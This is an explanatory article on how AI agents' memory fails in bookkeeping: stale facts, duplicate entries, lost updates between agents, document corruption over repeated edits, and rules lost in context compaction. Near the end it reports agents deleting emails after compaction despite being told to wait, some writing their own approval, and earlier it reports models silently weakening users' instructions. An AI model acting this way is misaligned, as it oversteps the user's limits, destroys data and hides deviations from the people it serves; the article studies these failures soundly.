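| GPT-4.1 mini | 82% | 63% |
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 64% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 77% |

GPT-5.4 answered 13 questions correctly with the conversations in view but not with the notes, and one with the notes but not with the conversations. Patel concludes that models understand updates well but fail to maintain them in memory. However, the gap may be partly due to the shortness of the notes, since 300 characters is only about 50 words. When asked where Rachel had moved, GPT-5.4 replied that it had no information about her, so its notes had lost her altogether instead of keeping an outdated address. Patel reports no matching test on facts that never changed, so the results don't show whether short notes lose those facts as well.

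Patel tested whether longer notes would help in a follow-up with 25 questions and GPT-4.1 mini. Adding unrelated conversations, for a total of about 48 per question, lowered accuracy from 68% to 28%. With notes 24 times as long, accuracy was still 28%, with four answers corrected and four newly wrong. This is some evidence that the character limit wasn't to blame, although a sample of 25 could easily miss a moderate benefit.

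The shop's updates should be easier to recognize than these. A supplier's price notice is about as explicit as the changes in Patel's artificial histories, which took the form "X is now Y", and frontier models that could see those histories answered every question correctly. But the scoring program in the follow-up counted "25 minutes" as correct when the full answer was "25 minutes and 50 seconds", and a shop owner would need exact prices.

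Training helps a little. Patel trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 2,000 artificial histories, rewarding it for answering with the current value. The model then answered 13 of the 78 real questions correctly, up from 7. Commercial products have improved much more. Patel cites OpenAI's own evaluation, in which ChatGPT's memory updated outdated context correctly 75.1% of the time, up from 9.4% in 2024.

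Keeping old entries but hiding them from the agent causes a different kind of error. Mullick and Tüzün (2026), in *Knowing the Store*, sort entries into active, superseded, retracted and expired. Their earlier memory system, FR-Bank, labels every entry, but by default its searches return only active ones. With that setting, it passed only 5% of questions about retracted plans. Suppose the owner orders 40 lamps, tells the agent to clear a shelf for them, and then cancels the order. If the agent's search returns the note about the shelf but not the cancelled order, the agent may tell a customer that lamps are on the way. It needs to see the order labelled "cancelled".

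Expired entries are harder to notice, because no message arrives to trigger an update. Mullick and Tüzün point out that such an entry can still carry an "active" label. A discount that ended on 30 April would look current in May unless the software compared its end date with today's date.

### Duplicate entries

Agents also save the same fact more than once. In *Memory in the Loop*, Khan and Lipizzi (2026) gave four GPT-5 models a trip to plan. The user stated five constraints early on, such as being vegetarian, but each model saw only the last four messages. The model could save facts to a store and later retrieve the eight entries that best matched its query.

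The store kept all 244 entries the models wrote. But the models couldn't see their earlier saves, so they saved the same constraint again in new words, sometimes leaving four copies. These copies took up places among the eight entries retrieved, so some constraints were never retrieved. On average, the models listed between 3.6 and 4.8 of the five constraints. Khan and Lipizzi then added a check that skipped a save if its similarity to an existing entry was 0.70 or more. It blocked 109 saves, and the averages rose to between 4.8 and 5.0. The check never rejected a new constraint, because no two different constraints had a similarity above 0.496.

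Ledger lines are harder to tell apart by similarity. In another experiment in the same paper, security alerts about different incidents reached a similarity of 0.94 when they shared a template, while rewordings of the same alert had a median of only 0.58. If supplier 0417 delivers 12 blue mugs at $4.80 twice, the second entry will look like a copy of the first. The travel-planning check also returned "saved" to the model whether or not it had saved anything. In the shop, the second delivery would then be missing from the ledger even though the agent had received confirmation that it was saved. The delivery note number is a much better test for duplicates. A database can reject a second entry with the same supplier and note number, and report the rejection to the agent.

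A software bug did more damage than any pattern in the models' behavior. Until Khan and Lipizzi fixed it, the bug gave entries identifiers that were already in use, and the collisions destroyed 47% of writes in those early runs.

### Two agents and one stock count

As the shop grows, the owner sets up a second agent, so one handles sales and the other deliveries. Both update the stock count for blue mugs, which stands at 40. The sales agent sells 3 at about the time the delivery agent receives 10.

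| Step | Sales agent | Delivery agent | Stored count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads 40 | | 40 |
| 2 | | Reads 40 | 40 |
| 3 | Subtracts 3 and writes 37 | | 37 |
| 4 | | Adds 10 and writes 50 | 50 |

The count should be 47. Both agents did their arithmetic correctly, but the last write erased the sale, an error database engineers call a lost update. If the sales agent had written last, the count would be 37 and the delivery would be missing.

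Version checks prevent one agent from unknowingly overwriting another's update. Each time the store returns the count, it also returns a version number, say 7. The sales agent asks the store to write 37 only if the version is still 7. The store accepts the write and moves to version 8. When the delivery agent asks to write 50 only if the version is still 7, the store rejects the write. The delivery agent reads the count again, gets 37 and version 8, adds the 10 delivered, and writes 47.

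With atomic increments, the agents send the change instead of the result. One sends "subtract 3" and the other "add 10", and the database applies each to the latest count in a single step that nothing can interrupt. The count ends at 47 in either order. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) draws a distinction between kinds of writes that matters when an agent retries one. Repeating "set the count to 47" does no harm, but repeating "add 10" does. If the connection fails before the confirmation arrives and the delivery agent tries again, the count becomes 57. Attaching the delivery note number to the change lets the database recognize the repeat and ignore it.

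Agents are more exposed to lost updates than ordinary programs. Khan (2026) notes in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* that a model can spend seconds or minutes generating text between reading a value and writing a new one, and another agent can change the value in that time.

Researchers have only recently begun to study this in agent memory. *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective* (March 2026) observed that nobody had formally defined consistency for memory that several agents share. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (June 2026) listed four basic failures of such memory, including outdated values that spread between agents and contradictions that persist.

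Khan showed that the conflicts happen in real software by reproducing a silent lost update in deer-flow, a widely used agent application from ByteDance, with the project's own regression test. In 300 sessions with GPT-4o, agents acted on outdated values in 1%, 35% or 100% of sessions, depending on the task. Khan designed the tasks at both extremes to produce those results, so the figures don't indicate how common the problem is in practice. Many of the conflicts were also harmless. In the task with the 100% rate, only 43 of 143 outdated reads changed the agent's decision.

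In a second paper, *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026), four agents wrote to the same shared entry, and in all 20 trials some of them silently overwrote others' work. In a longer experiment, letting the last write win preserved 10 of every 40 contributions, while version checks preserved all 40. Three storage systems with version checks, including the common databases PostgreSQL and Redis, rejected 427,308 conflicting writes with no corruption. Standard software can therefore prevent lost updates, provided the agents' tools use this protection.

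Preserving every contribution doesn't always improve the result. When Khan's agents wrote a shared text, it contained contradictions in every case with version checks and in 85.6% of cases without them. Sales and deliveries can be added up, but when two agents report different prices for the same mug, they need one of the rules described earlier to resolve the conflict.

The overhead of refusing conflicting writes depends on how much work each refusal wastes. Lyu and colleagues ran ten tasks in which agents' changes were bound to conflict. Without coordination, agents passed 13% of trials. Locks, which make other agents wait, caused 0.81 deadlocks per trial and saved almost no time over running the agents one after another. Checking for conflicts at the end and restarting the whole task used 1.83 times as many tokens as running the agents in turn. Lyu and colleagues' own system notifies an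 agent of changes and lets it repair only the affected steps. It used 1.15 times as many tokens as running the agents in turn and was 1.4 times as fast. Khan found a smaller overhead for conflict checks, about 8% more tokens, on one task where conflicts were rarer.

A shop can avoid nearly all of this extra work if the tool that books a sale reads and changes the count in one database operation. The model then doesn't run between the read and the write, so repeating a refused write takes a fraction of a second.

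### What to delete

The usual reason to overwrite is that old entries get in the way. Mem0 tells customers to expect memories to keep accumulating now that its software only adds them. Five old mug prices compete with the current one for places in a search result, much as the duplicate constraints did. Overwriting is reasonable for a customer's favorite color, since nobody will audit it. For prices and payments, a search that returns current entries and any cancellations by default removes most of the clutter while keeping the history that auditors expect.

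Privacy is a better reason to destroy data. If a customer asks the shop to erase a phone number, marking it as superseded isn't enough, because anyone with access to the history can still read it. The features that protect the ledger make erasure harder. TOKI deliberately keeps replaced facts recoverable, and Zep keeps the original messages. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to erasure but makes an exception for data that the law requires an organization to keep. The shop may therefore have to keep an invoice even after erasing the customer's phone number.

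The shop can prepare for such requests by storing contact details in a separate customer table and putting only a customer number in the ledger. Deleting the customer's row then removes the phone number without changing any amounts in the ledger. Copies of the phone number may remain in the raw log, extracted facts, search index and backups. Links between facts and their source messages, such as Zep's, help the owner find the extracted copies. Mem0 has expiry dates and a delete command, but the owner has to know which entries to remove. The software can log when the owner erased a phone number and that the customer requested it, without logging the number.

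## Editing a document many times over

A price in a database stays the same until a command changes its row. Many agents instead keep their records in text files, and change a file by rewriting all of it. Suppose the shop's ledger is such a file. In June the accountant asks for a separate list for each type of expense, so the agent splits the ledger. A week later the owner wants a single file again, so the agent merges the lists. Neither request involves changing an amount, but the model has generated every line of the ledger twice and could have changed any of them by mistake.

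In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (April 2026), Microsoft researchers Laban, Schnabel and Neville tested how well documents survive repeated editing by AI models. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 kinds of document, including Python code, crystal structures, recipes, subtitles and accounts. They published results for 19 models from six developers.

### An edit and its inverse

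To test an edit, someone normally has to write out the correct result first. Laban and colleagues avoid this by using edits that a second edit can reverse. One of their documents is a real ledger from Hack Club, a nonprofit. In one task, the model splits the ledger into one file per expense category, and in the inverse task it merges the files in date order. Other tasks convert the amounts to euros or rewrite the ledger in the format of an accounting program. A model that makes no mistakes ends up with the original ledger, so software only has to compare the two versions.

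Each half runs as a separate session. The model that merges the files has never seen the original, so if the first session turned $4.80 into $4.08, the second has no way of knowing. An edit and its inverse make one round trip, or two interactions. The main experiment chains ten round trips, each starting from whatever the last one left behind. In symbols:

t = LLM(s, instruction)

ŝ = LLM(t, inverse instruction)

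RS@k = sim(s, ŝ after k/2 round trips)

Here, s is the original document, t is the edited one, and ŝ is the model's reconstruction. RS@k, the reconstruction score after k interactions, runs from 0 to 100%, and a perfect model would stay at 100% for any k.

The similarity function sim is different for each kind of document. For a recipe, a program extracts the ingredients, steps and tips and compares them with the original's. Changing 200 grams of butter to 0.2 kilograms doesn't affect the score, while changing it to 800 grams lowers it. Laban and colleagues also required that deleting a tenth of a document lower its score by at least a tenth. The score is therefore a fair guide to how much of the content is intact, though it isn't a count of correct entries.

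A model could cheat by returning the document unchanged both times. To check for this, Laban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 classify 12,409 steps. By its classification, the models attempted at least part of the edit in 93.8% of steps and only part of it in 16.7%. Partial edits are easier to reverse, so the published scores may be slightly too high.

The benchmark has 310 sets of documents, about six for each kind. A typical document has 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, which would be 40 to 100 entries at the shop, or one to two days' work. The model also receives 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related material that it doesn't need. For the ledger, this includes Hack Club's policy on reimbursing expenses.

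### Scores after 20 interactions

All 19 models damaged the documents, and at first the damage grew with every round trip. These are the average scores of six of the models, in percent.

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
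| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

The top three models lost 25% on average, and the average loss across all 19 was 50%. A short test would have predicted these results poorly, because GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two interactions but were 16 points apart after 20.

Python code was the main exception. Laban and colleagues call a model ready for a kind of document if it still scores at least 98% after 20 interactions, and 17 of the 19 models met that standard for Python. Most models met it for no other kind of document. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, met it for 11 of the 52 kinds. Laban and colleagues link the models' strength in code to training, since developers can check code automatically and reward a model for getting it right.

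GPT-5.2 also preserved repetitive documents with many numbers better than prose. Ledgers did not do well, even though they are repetitive and full of numbers. On the accounting documents, Gemini 3.1 Pro finished between 80% and 90%, GPT-5.4 between 70% and 80%, and Claude Opus 4.6 between 55% and 70%. On spreadsheets, all 19 models finished below 55%. There were only about six documents of each kind, so the models' ranking on accounting could easily change with another sample, but the scores are generally much too low for bookkeeping.

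### Missing entries and wrong entries

Most documents came through several round trips nearly intact and then lost a large part of their content in one, rather than losing a few details with each edit, as the smooth fall in the averages suggests. Laban and colleagues call a drop of at least 10 points in a single round trip a critical failure, and these caused more than 80% of the total loss for every model. Claude Opus 4.6 had a critical failure on the first round trip in 13.7% of runs, and by the tenth, 49.7% of its runs had had at least one. A shop that compared the ledger before and after each edit would notice damage on that scale, but it would need a finer check to find a single wrong digit.

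The losses consist of deletion, where content disappears, and corruption, where it is still there but wrong. To separate them, Laban and colleagues counted the parts of each document, such as the entries in a ledger, before and after:

coverage = min(entries returned / original entries, 1)

deletion = 1 − coverage

corruption = coverage − score

If a model returns 97 of 100 entries and the document scores 0.90, deletion accounts for 0.03 of the loss and corruption for 0.07. Deletion accounted for 70% to 73% of the loss for the weakest models, GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22% to 27% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

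This method uses only the number of entries, so it can miss deletions. If a model drops three deliveries and invents three others, the total is still right, and the formula counts the whole loss as corruption. Laban and colleagues therefore also labelled individual failures by type. Deletion made up 35% of failures overall and 28% for Claude Opus 4.6, so corruption was the larger problem for the better models by either method.

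That makes the better models' mistakes harder to find. The owner can discover a missing delivery by counting lines, but counting won't reveal that the mugs are wrongly listed at $4.08. Adding up the amounts would expose that error, but not a wrong date or supplier number.

### Testing the compounding formula

It's natural to expect that losses compound. Let p be the share of the intact content that one round trip damages. After the first round trip, 1 − p is intact. The second damages a share p of that, which leaves

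(1 − p) − p(1 − p) = (1 − p)²

and after n round trips, (1 − p)^n is intact. The earlier estimate for a ledger that an agent rewrites every night used this formula with p = 0.001. It assumes that p never changes and that no later edit repairs earlier damage.

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 94.2% after one round trip, so p is 0.058.

| Round trips | Predicted score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.2% | 94.2% |
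| 2 | 88.7% | 90.1% |
| 3 | 83.6% | 86.8% |
| 5 | 74.2% | 79.5% |
| 10 | 55.0% | 73.1% |

The formula's prediction is nearly right for two or three round trips but 18 points too low after ten. Its predictions for the other models are also too low. The closest is for GPT-5, with a predicted score of 41% and an actual score of 48%.

The model must therefore have lost content more slowly as the test went on. According to the published scores, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 5.8% of the content that was still intact on the first round trip, about 4.2% on each of the next four, and about 1.7% on each of the last five. Laban and colleagues also ran four GPT models for 50 round trips, or 100 interactions. GPT-5.4 finished with a score of 58.7%, while the formula predicts about 5%. After the tenth round trip it lost only about 0.5% per trip, but none of the four models stopped losing content altogether.

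One reason the losses slow down is that the edits repeat. Each set of documents has only five to ten tasks, so most of the later round trips use a task that the model has already done. When Laban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 do the same edit and its inverse ten times, it finished at 87.1%, compared with 66.9% when the tasks varied. A new type of edit seems to cause new types of error and to do most of its damage the first time. This also fits the timing of Claude Opus 4.6's losses, which slowed down most at the sixth round trip, the first that can repeat a task. Laban and colleagues expect that scores would be even lower if every task were new.

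Averaging also makes the losses appear to slow down. If half of the documents lost nothing and the other half lost 11.6% of their remaining content on every round trip, the average loss on the first round trip would be 5.8%, the same as for Claude Opus 4.6. After ten round trips, the first half would still be at 100% and the second half at 29%, for an average of about 65%. That is ten points above the formula's prediction, even though the rate of loss didn't change in either half. The real documents differ at least this much, as the results for Python and spreadsheets show. Critical failures follow the same pattern. If every run had a 13.7% chance of a critical failure on each round trip, 77% of runs would have had one by the end, but only half did. The paper doesn't measure how much of the slowdown comes from averaging and how much from repetition.

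A shop's agent mostly repeats a few kinds of edit, such as adding a delivery or correcting a price, so the test with a single repeated edit is probably closer to its routine. But a score of 87.1% is still very poor for a ledger. The test documents also received no new entries, while the shop adds 50 a day, and each of those would go through its own first rewrites, when losses are heaviest.

### Longer files and unrelated documents

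GPT-5.4 scored lower on longer documents, and the gap grew with more interactions. Laban and colleagues tested it on accounts and four other kinds of document, making six versions of each document that ranged from about 1,000 to 10,000 tokens. After two interactions, the shortest versions scored 97.3% and the longest 90.1%. After 20, the shortest scored 91.4% and the longest 59.9%. Each extra 1,000 tokens lowered the score by about 0.7 points after two interactions and 3.6 points after 20.

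At the shop, 10,000 tokens is four days of entries. The full year's ledger would be 90 times as long, far outside the range of the test. If the agent starts a new file every day, it never has to rewrite more than about 2,500 tokens, and a bad edit on Tuesday can't change Monday's entries.

Unneeded material in the context window also lowered scores, and again a test of one or two edits would have shown almost no problem. When Laban and colleagues removed this material, GPT-5.4's score rose only from 94.3% to 94.7% after two interactions, but from 71.5% to 77.8% after 20. The other three models they tested gained between 3 and 8 points by the end.

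### File tools and Microsoft's reply

In the main experiment, the models had no tools and wrote out the complete edited files as their answers. Laban and colleagues also tested four GPT models with tools for reading, writing and deleting files and for running Python code. All four did worse with the tools, even though an agent with access to the files can change one line and leave the rest alone. After 20 interactions, GPT-5.4 scored 68.3% with tools and 71.5% without, and GPT-4.1 scored 40.4% with tools and 49.5% without.

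Details of the harness explain much of this. The writing tool replaced a whole file, and no tool could change a single line. A Python script could have done that, but GPT-4.1 relied on code alone for only 10% of its edits and GPT-5.4 for 45%. Otherwise they usually rewrote the whole file, as they had without tools. With tools, they also needed 8 to 12 tool calls per edit and read two to five times as many tokens, and models tend to make more mistakes with longer contexts. The tasks also gave code less of an advantage, because Laban and colleagues had left out anything that a short program could do easily.

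After the paper attracted attention, Microsoft published a clarification, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. It describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test of long tasks with little human supervision, and the harness as a simplified one that doesn't represent products built for particular kinds of work. According to Microsoft, such products can reduce the losses by checking their results and using specialized tools. The note repeats the main findings of roughly 19% to 34% losses for strong models over 20 interactions and less than 1% for Python.

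The point about the harness is fair, and the paper makes it too. But Microsoft gives no measurements of how well any product preserves documents, so the note shows only that the losses may be avoidable. An agent that keeps its notes in text files may also have a harness much like the paper's, with a tool that overwrites files and nothing that checks the result.

### Evidence from newer models

The developers of all the leading models in DELEGATE-52 have since released stronger ones. There appears to be no published rerun with the models of late 2026, but scores have probably risen a good deal, since the GPT models improved from 14.7% to 71.5% in the 16 months between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4.

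Research on related tasks suggests that the problem hasn't disappeared. *RepoTrace* (2026) had an agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro change software over a series of rounds, then reran the tests from earlier rounds to check that older features still worked. The share of those tests that passed fell from 85% at round 2 to 15% at round 11. With an added system for tracing the requirements of earlier rounds, it stayed above 80% throughout. Models' good results on Python in DELEGATE-52 therefore don't mean that code is safe in general, because that benchmark follows each edit with its inverse, while the requirements in *RepoTrace* kept accumulating.

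Office files are closer to what a shop uses. *The Last Mile Is the File* (2026) tests whether an agent can edit part of such a file without changing the rest. In a set of 50 easy tasks, each of the three systems tested (WorkBuddy, Doubao and Codex) failed at least one. Codex scored 90 out of 100 on the first task but still failed, because the strict check, which is the kind a ledger needs, required everything to be right.

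### Rewriting a file or patching it

A patch is an instruction to change a particular piece of text, such as "replace line 212 with the following". The model writes only the new line, and ordinary software copies the rest exactly.

An agent that rewrites a whole file for each correction has many more chances to introduce errors than one that patches only the entries that change. Suppose a month's ledger has 1,500 entries, and the owner asks for 20 corrections. The first agent would write 30,000 entries and the second would write 20. If the model garbles one in every 10,000 entries it writes (an invented rate), rewriting spoils about three entries, and patching has about a 0.2% chance of spoiling one.

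*PatchWrite* (Yang, 2026) built this idea into software for drafting scientific papers. The model sees the text with numbered lines and may replace a range of at most 40 lines. The software accepts the patch only if the document still compiles and every citation and experimental result in it appears in the project's records. Otherwise it keeps the last good version.

Yang planted eight kinds of fault in 24 short articles, 192 cases in all, and compared a scripted patch with a scripted rewrite of the whole section. The rewrite script always changed 12 to 16 in an unrelated sentence about a model with 12 layers, so that sentence survived none of the 192 rewrites. It survived all 192 patches. The experiment shows that a patch protects the lines it doesn't touch, and that a rewritten document can compile with a wrong number in it. Because the error was scripted, the results don't show how often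 a real model makes such a mistake.

A second experiment used a real model, qwen3.7-plus, to write the patches. The software accepted 75% of them. It rejected the rest because the model tried to delete a line by replacing it with nothing, and the software didn't allow empty replacements. Adding one line to the prompt raised acceptance to 100%, but the share of accepted patches that passed the test for having fixed the fault fell from 93.75% to 84.9%. In many cases the model had only turned the faulty line into a comment.

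Patches can also go wrong. In the run with 75% acceptance, about 6% of the accepted patches failed to preserve the unrelated sentence about the 12 layers. A patch protects only the lines outside its range, and a model can choose the wrong range. If the agent confuses line 212 of the ledger with line 221, it will replace some other delivery with the corrected entry for the mugs. Line numbers also shift whenever someone inserts a line, so Yang's software renumbers the lines after each change. For extra protection, the patch could include the old text, and the software could reject the patch unless that text matches the line.

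The check on numbers, like the similar one for new entries, also doesn't catch a correct number entered in the wrong place. When a patch fails, Yang's system rewrites the whole section, which brings back the original risk when the model is already having trouble. A shop would do better to leave the ledger unchanged and ask the owner.

Splitting a ledger by category moves every line, so an agent can't do it with a small patch. It can instead write the accountant's lists as separate files and leave the original ledger unchanged, so nothing has to be merged back later.

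### Changes that nobody requested

So far the errors have looked like accidents. Models also change text because they consider the new version better. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, studied this in programming, where tests can confirm that a small fix would have been enough. They took 400 short Python functions and planted one or two small bugs in each. Since they knew exactly what they had changed, they also knew the smallest repair. They measured unnecessary editing as

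excess = d(model's version, faulty version) − d(smallest repair, faulty version)

where d is the number of tokens that differ, divided by the length of the longer version. Take a page of the ledger with 100 tokens, one of which is a wrong price. The smallest repair has a distance of 0.01. If the agent corrects the price and also rewords 20 other tokens, the distance is 0.21 and the excess is 0.20.

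The models did about that, with an average excess of 0.195 across 50 combinations of model and settings. In one case, changing a single line would have fixed the bug, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, mostly to guard against problems that the tests didn't cover. Both repairs passed the same tests. Some large repairs were reasonable, since human reviewers judged about 18% of a sample to be valid alternatives.

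Stronger models didn't always make fewer unnecessary changes. GPT-5.5 at its high reasoning setting fixed 82% of the bugs but had more than four times the excess of Claude Opus 4.7. Asking the models to keep as much of the original code as possible helped in every case, lowering the average excess to 0.131 and raising the share of successful repairs by 2.3 points. Zhu and colleagues reduced the excess further, to 0.050, by training a model with rewards for small repairs. The owner can easily add the same request to the agent's instructions, but it reduces unnecessary changes without ruling them out, and a ledger has no tests to show whether a change was harmless.

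Models also make unrequested changes when they write new text. *I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) tested 15 models on 145 business requests each, such as drafting payment terms the parties had already negotiated, and measured how often a model weakened or altered the instructions without telling the user. Claude Opus 5.5 did this in 42.8% of cases and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7%, while the other 13 models averaged 5.8%. On finance requests, the two Claude models had a combined rate of 65.4%. When AlShikh challenged 65 of their changes, the models admitted in about three quarters of cases that they had substituted their own judgment.

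These were single drafts, so the figures don't measure how such changes build up over repeated edits. They do show a limit of patching, which protects only the lines the agent isn't editing. If the owner agrees to pay supplier 0417 within 45 days and the agent writes 30 because that seems more prudent, the patch will store the wrong term even though it leaves every other line intact.

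## Summarizing a full context window

An agent can keep its ledger intact and still forget the owner's instructions. Suppose the owner's first message in March includes the rule "Don't pay any supplier until I confirm." The agent has no file for such rules, so this one exists only in its context window. Each delivery adds a note, a tool call and a confirmation to the same window. If these take 500 tokens per entry (an invented figure), the shop's 50 entries a day add 150,000 tokens every six days. The harness may then replace the whole conversation with a summary, which is called compaction. At that rate, it would do so about 60 times a year.

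### From trigger to continuation

Compaction starts when the conversation reaches a set length. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Compaction* gives a default of 150,000 tokens and a minimum of 50,000. Other software sets the length as a share of the context window. For Inspect, the testing software of the British government's AI Security Institute, the institute's own *Compaction* page gives a default of 90%.

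The software then prompts the model for a summary. In its default prompt, Anthropic tells the model that the summary may replace the conversation and is meant to let the work continue. The model should "Write down anything that would be helpful, including the state, next steps, learnings etc." The prompt doesn't mention the user's rules. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a version that runs on the developer's own machine and uses a longer prompt, which does request constraints, preferences and promises made to the user.

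The software then replaces the old messages with the summary. In Anthropic's example, this reduces nearly 100,000 tokens of messages to 2,000 to 3,000. The model continues from the summary as if it were the original conversation. As in MemGPT, each later summary also incorporates the previous one.

Anthropic now recommends compaction on demand, in which the developer's program decides when to compact. According to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, the program can keep the latest messages word for word, let the agent keep working while the model writes the summary, and replace the default prompt. OpenAI's *Compaction* describes a similar choice between compacting automatically at a threshold and compacting with a separate command. However, OpenAI encrypts the result and doesn't intend people to read it, so the owner couldn't check whether the rule about payments is still there.

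Anthropic lists tasks that need precise recall of early details, or exact state across many variables, as less suitable for compaction. Bookkeeping needs both.

### Other ways to make room

Much of an agent's context is old tool results, which software can clear without summarizing them. Anthropic's version starts clearing at 100,000 tokens by default, keeps the three most recent tool calls with their results, and replaces older results with a placeholder. No model rewrites anything, and the owner's messages stay in the window. But those messages keep accumulating, so a long deployment usually still needs summaries.

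The harness can also save the full history to a file before compacting and include the file's location in the summary. To save money, a developer can have a smaller model write the summary. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods in OpenCode, an open-source harness for programming agents. The table shows results on PaperBench, a test in which agents try to replicate machine learning papers. The baseline scores, using an ordinary summary, were 59% for GPT-5.4 and 38% for GPT-5.3-Codex.

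| Method | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear old tool results as well | About the same | About the same | About the same |
| Save the history to a file | About the same | About the same | Falls to about 24% |
| Let Claude Haiku 4.5 write the summary | About the same | Falls to 43% | Falls to 18% |
| Hide the agent's older reasoning from the summarizer | About the same | Falls to 43% | About the same |

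No method clearly beat an ordinary summary on any of the three benchmarks. Surprisingly, the saved history didn't help, even though an agent could in principle recover every lost detail from it. This may be because an agent won't search the history unless it suspects that something is missing.

Salle and colleagues also varied the context length that triggered compaction, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. The GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times per run on average at the lowest setting and no more than about twice at the highest, but the scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 barely changed. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 38% on PaperBench at 160,000 tokens and about 60% at 260,000 and above. The experiment used only three papers and two runs per task, so it could have missed differences of several points.

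Some harnesses warn the model before they remove anything, as MemGPT does. Anthropic and Inspect offer this, and OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, requires the model to save to memory before some compactions. The model still has to choose what to save, and it can leave things out just as it can in a summary.

### How little fits in a summary

Each six-day stretch at the shop has 300 entries. At 50 tokens each, they would need 15,000 tokens, so a 3,000-token summary can hold at most 60 of them in full. A better prompt can change which 60 are kept, and shorthand can fit in some more, but neither makes room for all the values.

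Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, tested a more extreme case. They invented 2,000 facts about drugs, one of which gives compound DRG-0042 a binding affinity of 47.3 nM for the target TGT-017. The facts came to 111,000 characters. Claude Sonnet 4.5 compressed them into a summary of about 3,000 characters, which is 1.5 per fact, fewer than the four needed to write "47.3".

Better wording wouldn't solve this. A keyboard has 95 printable characters, so 1.5 characters can distinguish at most 95^1.5, or about 930, possibilities, while a three-digit value has 1,000. Even a perfect code that stored the facts in a known order could not quite hold all the values, and it would have no room for the drug names. The same limit applies to any facts that can't be predicted from one another, which includes most of a shop's quantities, prices and supplier numbers.

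Zahn and Chana then asked the model about 20 of the facts. It answered eight correctly and replied that it didn't have the information for the other twelve. The paper's headline figure, that compaction destroys 60% of facts, comes from this test.

Eight correct answers out of 20 is implausibly good. If the same 40% of the 2,000 facts had survived, the summary would have stored 800 facts in an average of 3.75 characters each. In shorthand such as "0042 017 47.3", it would have room for about 214 facts, or 11%. If 11% survived, the chance of getting eight or more out of 20 right is below one in 1,000, so luck is a poor explanation. Perhaps the summary was longer than reported, or the invented facts followed a pattern that the model could compress. The paper doesn't discuss this discrepancy.

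Another experiment in the same paper also conflicts with this result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 25% of questions correctly after twofold compression and none after fivefold, tenfold or twentyfold compression, compared with 40% after 37-fold compression in the first experiment. The best model, Claude Opus, fell from 80% at twofold compression to 5% at twentyfold. These figures fit the arithmetic better, so the true loss at 37-fold compression is probably well above 60%. Lack of space isn't the only problem, because Sonnet 4.5 lost three quarters of the facts at twofold compression, when shorthand could have preserved nearly everything.

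Zahn and Chana may have a commercial interest in showing that summaries perform badly. Their contact address is at coretx.ai, and the paper promotes their own design for storing facts in a database. Anyone can check the arithmetic, but someone independent needs to rerun the tests to confirm their percentages.

### Project rules over three rounds

In the same paper, Zahn and Chana tested rules as well as facts. They scattered 20 project decisions through an 88-turn conversation, stating each once in passing. One was to retry a failed operation seven times instead of the usual three, and another was to avoid the Redis database because the client had vetoed it. They then had the model summarize the conversation, added more work, and had it summarize again.

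| Round | Total compression | Constraints intact | Partly intact | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9-fold | 91% | 9% | 0% |
| 2 | 17-fold | 62% | 1% | 37% |
| 3 | 31-fold | 46% | 1% | 53% |

These are averages over five runs, so they are more reliable than the results of the 20-question test. The first summary did well partly because it had about 2,600 characters (a ninth of 23,000), or 130 for each constraint. But the first round's result predicted the later ones poorly. If each round had preserved 91% of the constraints left by the previous one, 75% would have survived all three.

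Losing a rule is also harder to notice than losing a fact, because nobody asks about a missing rule. When Zahn and Chana asked about a missing fact, the model replied that it didn't know. When a rule was missing, it continued confidently with common defaults, such as three retries. At the shop, an agent that has lost the March price of the mugs will say so when the owner asks for it, but one that has lost the rule about payments will pay the next invoice on its due date, as most businesses do.

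### Deleting emails without permission

In February 2026 Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, reported that an OpenClaw agent had rushed to delete her inbox although she had told it to confirm before acting. The deletions reportedly began after compaction. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an experiment around this incident in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They gave an agent running on the open model gpt-oss-120b an inbox of 460 emails, asked it to suggest which ones to delete, and told it "don't act until I tell you to". The inbox exceeded the experiment's 100,000-token limit, so the harness had to compact once. A script then told the agent to keep going, without approving any deletions.

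In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted anything before compaction. After compaction, it deleted emails in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the instruction was missing from the summary.

Wang and colleagues produced the 100 sessions from only 20 separate runs, continuing each run from the same summary with five different wordings of "keep going". The instruction survived in five of the 20 summaries, and so in 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in two of those 25 sessions (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%). The difference is large, but it rests on only five summaries that kept the instruction. When the script repeated the instruction right after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of the 100 sessions. In some of these, it wrote its own approval or called the delete tool while asking for confirmation.

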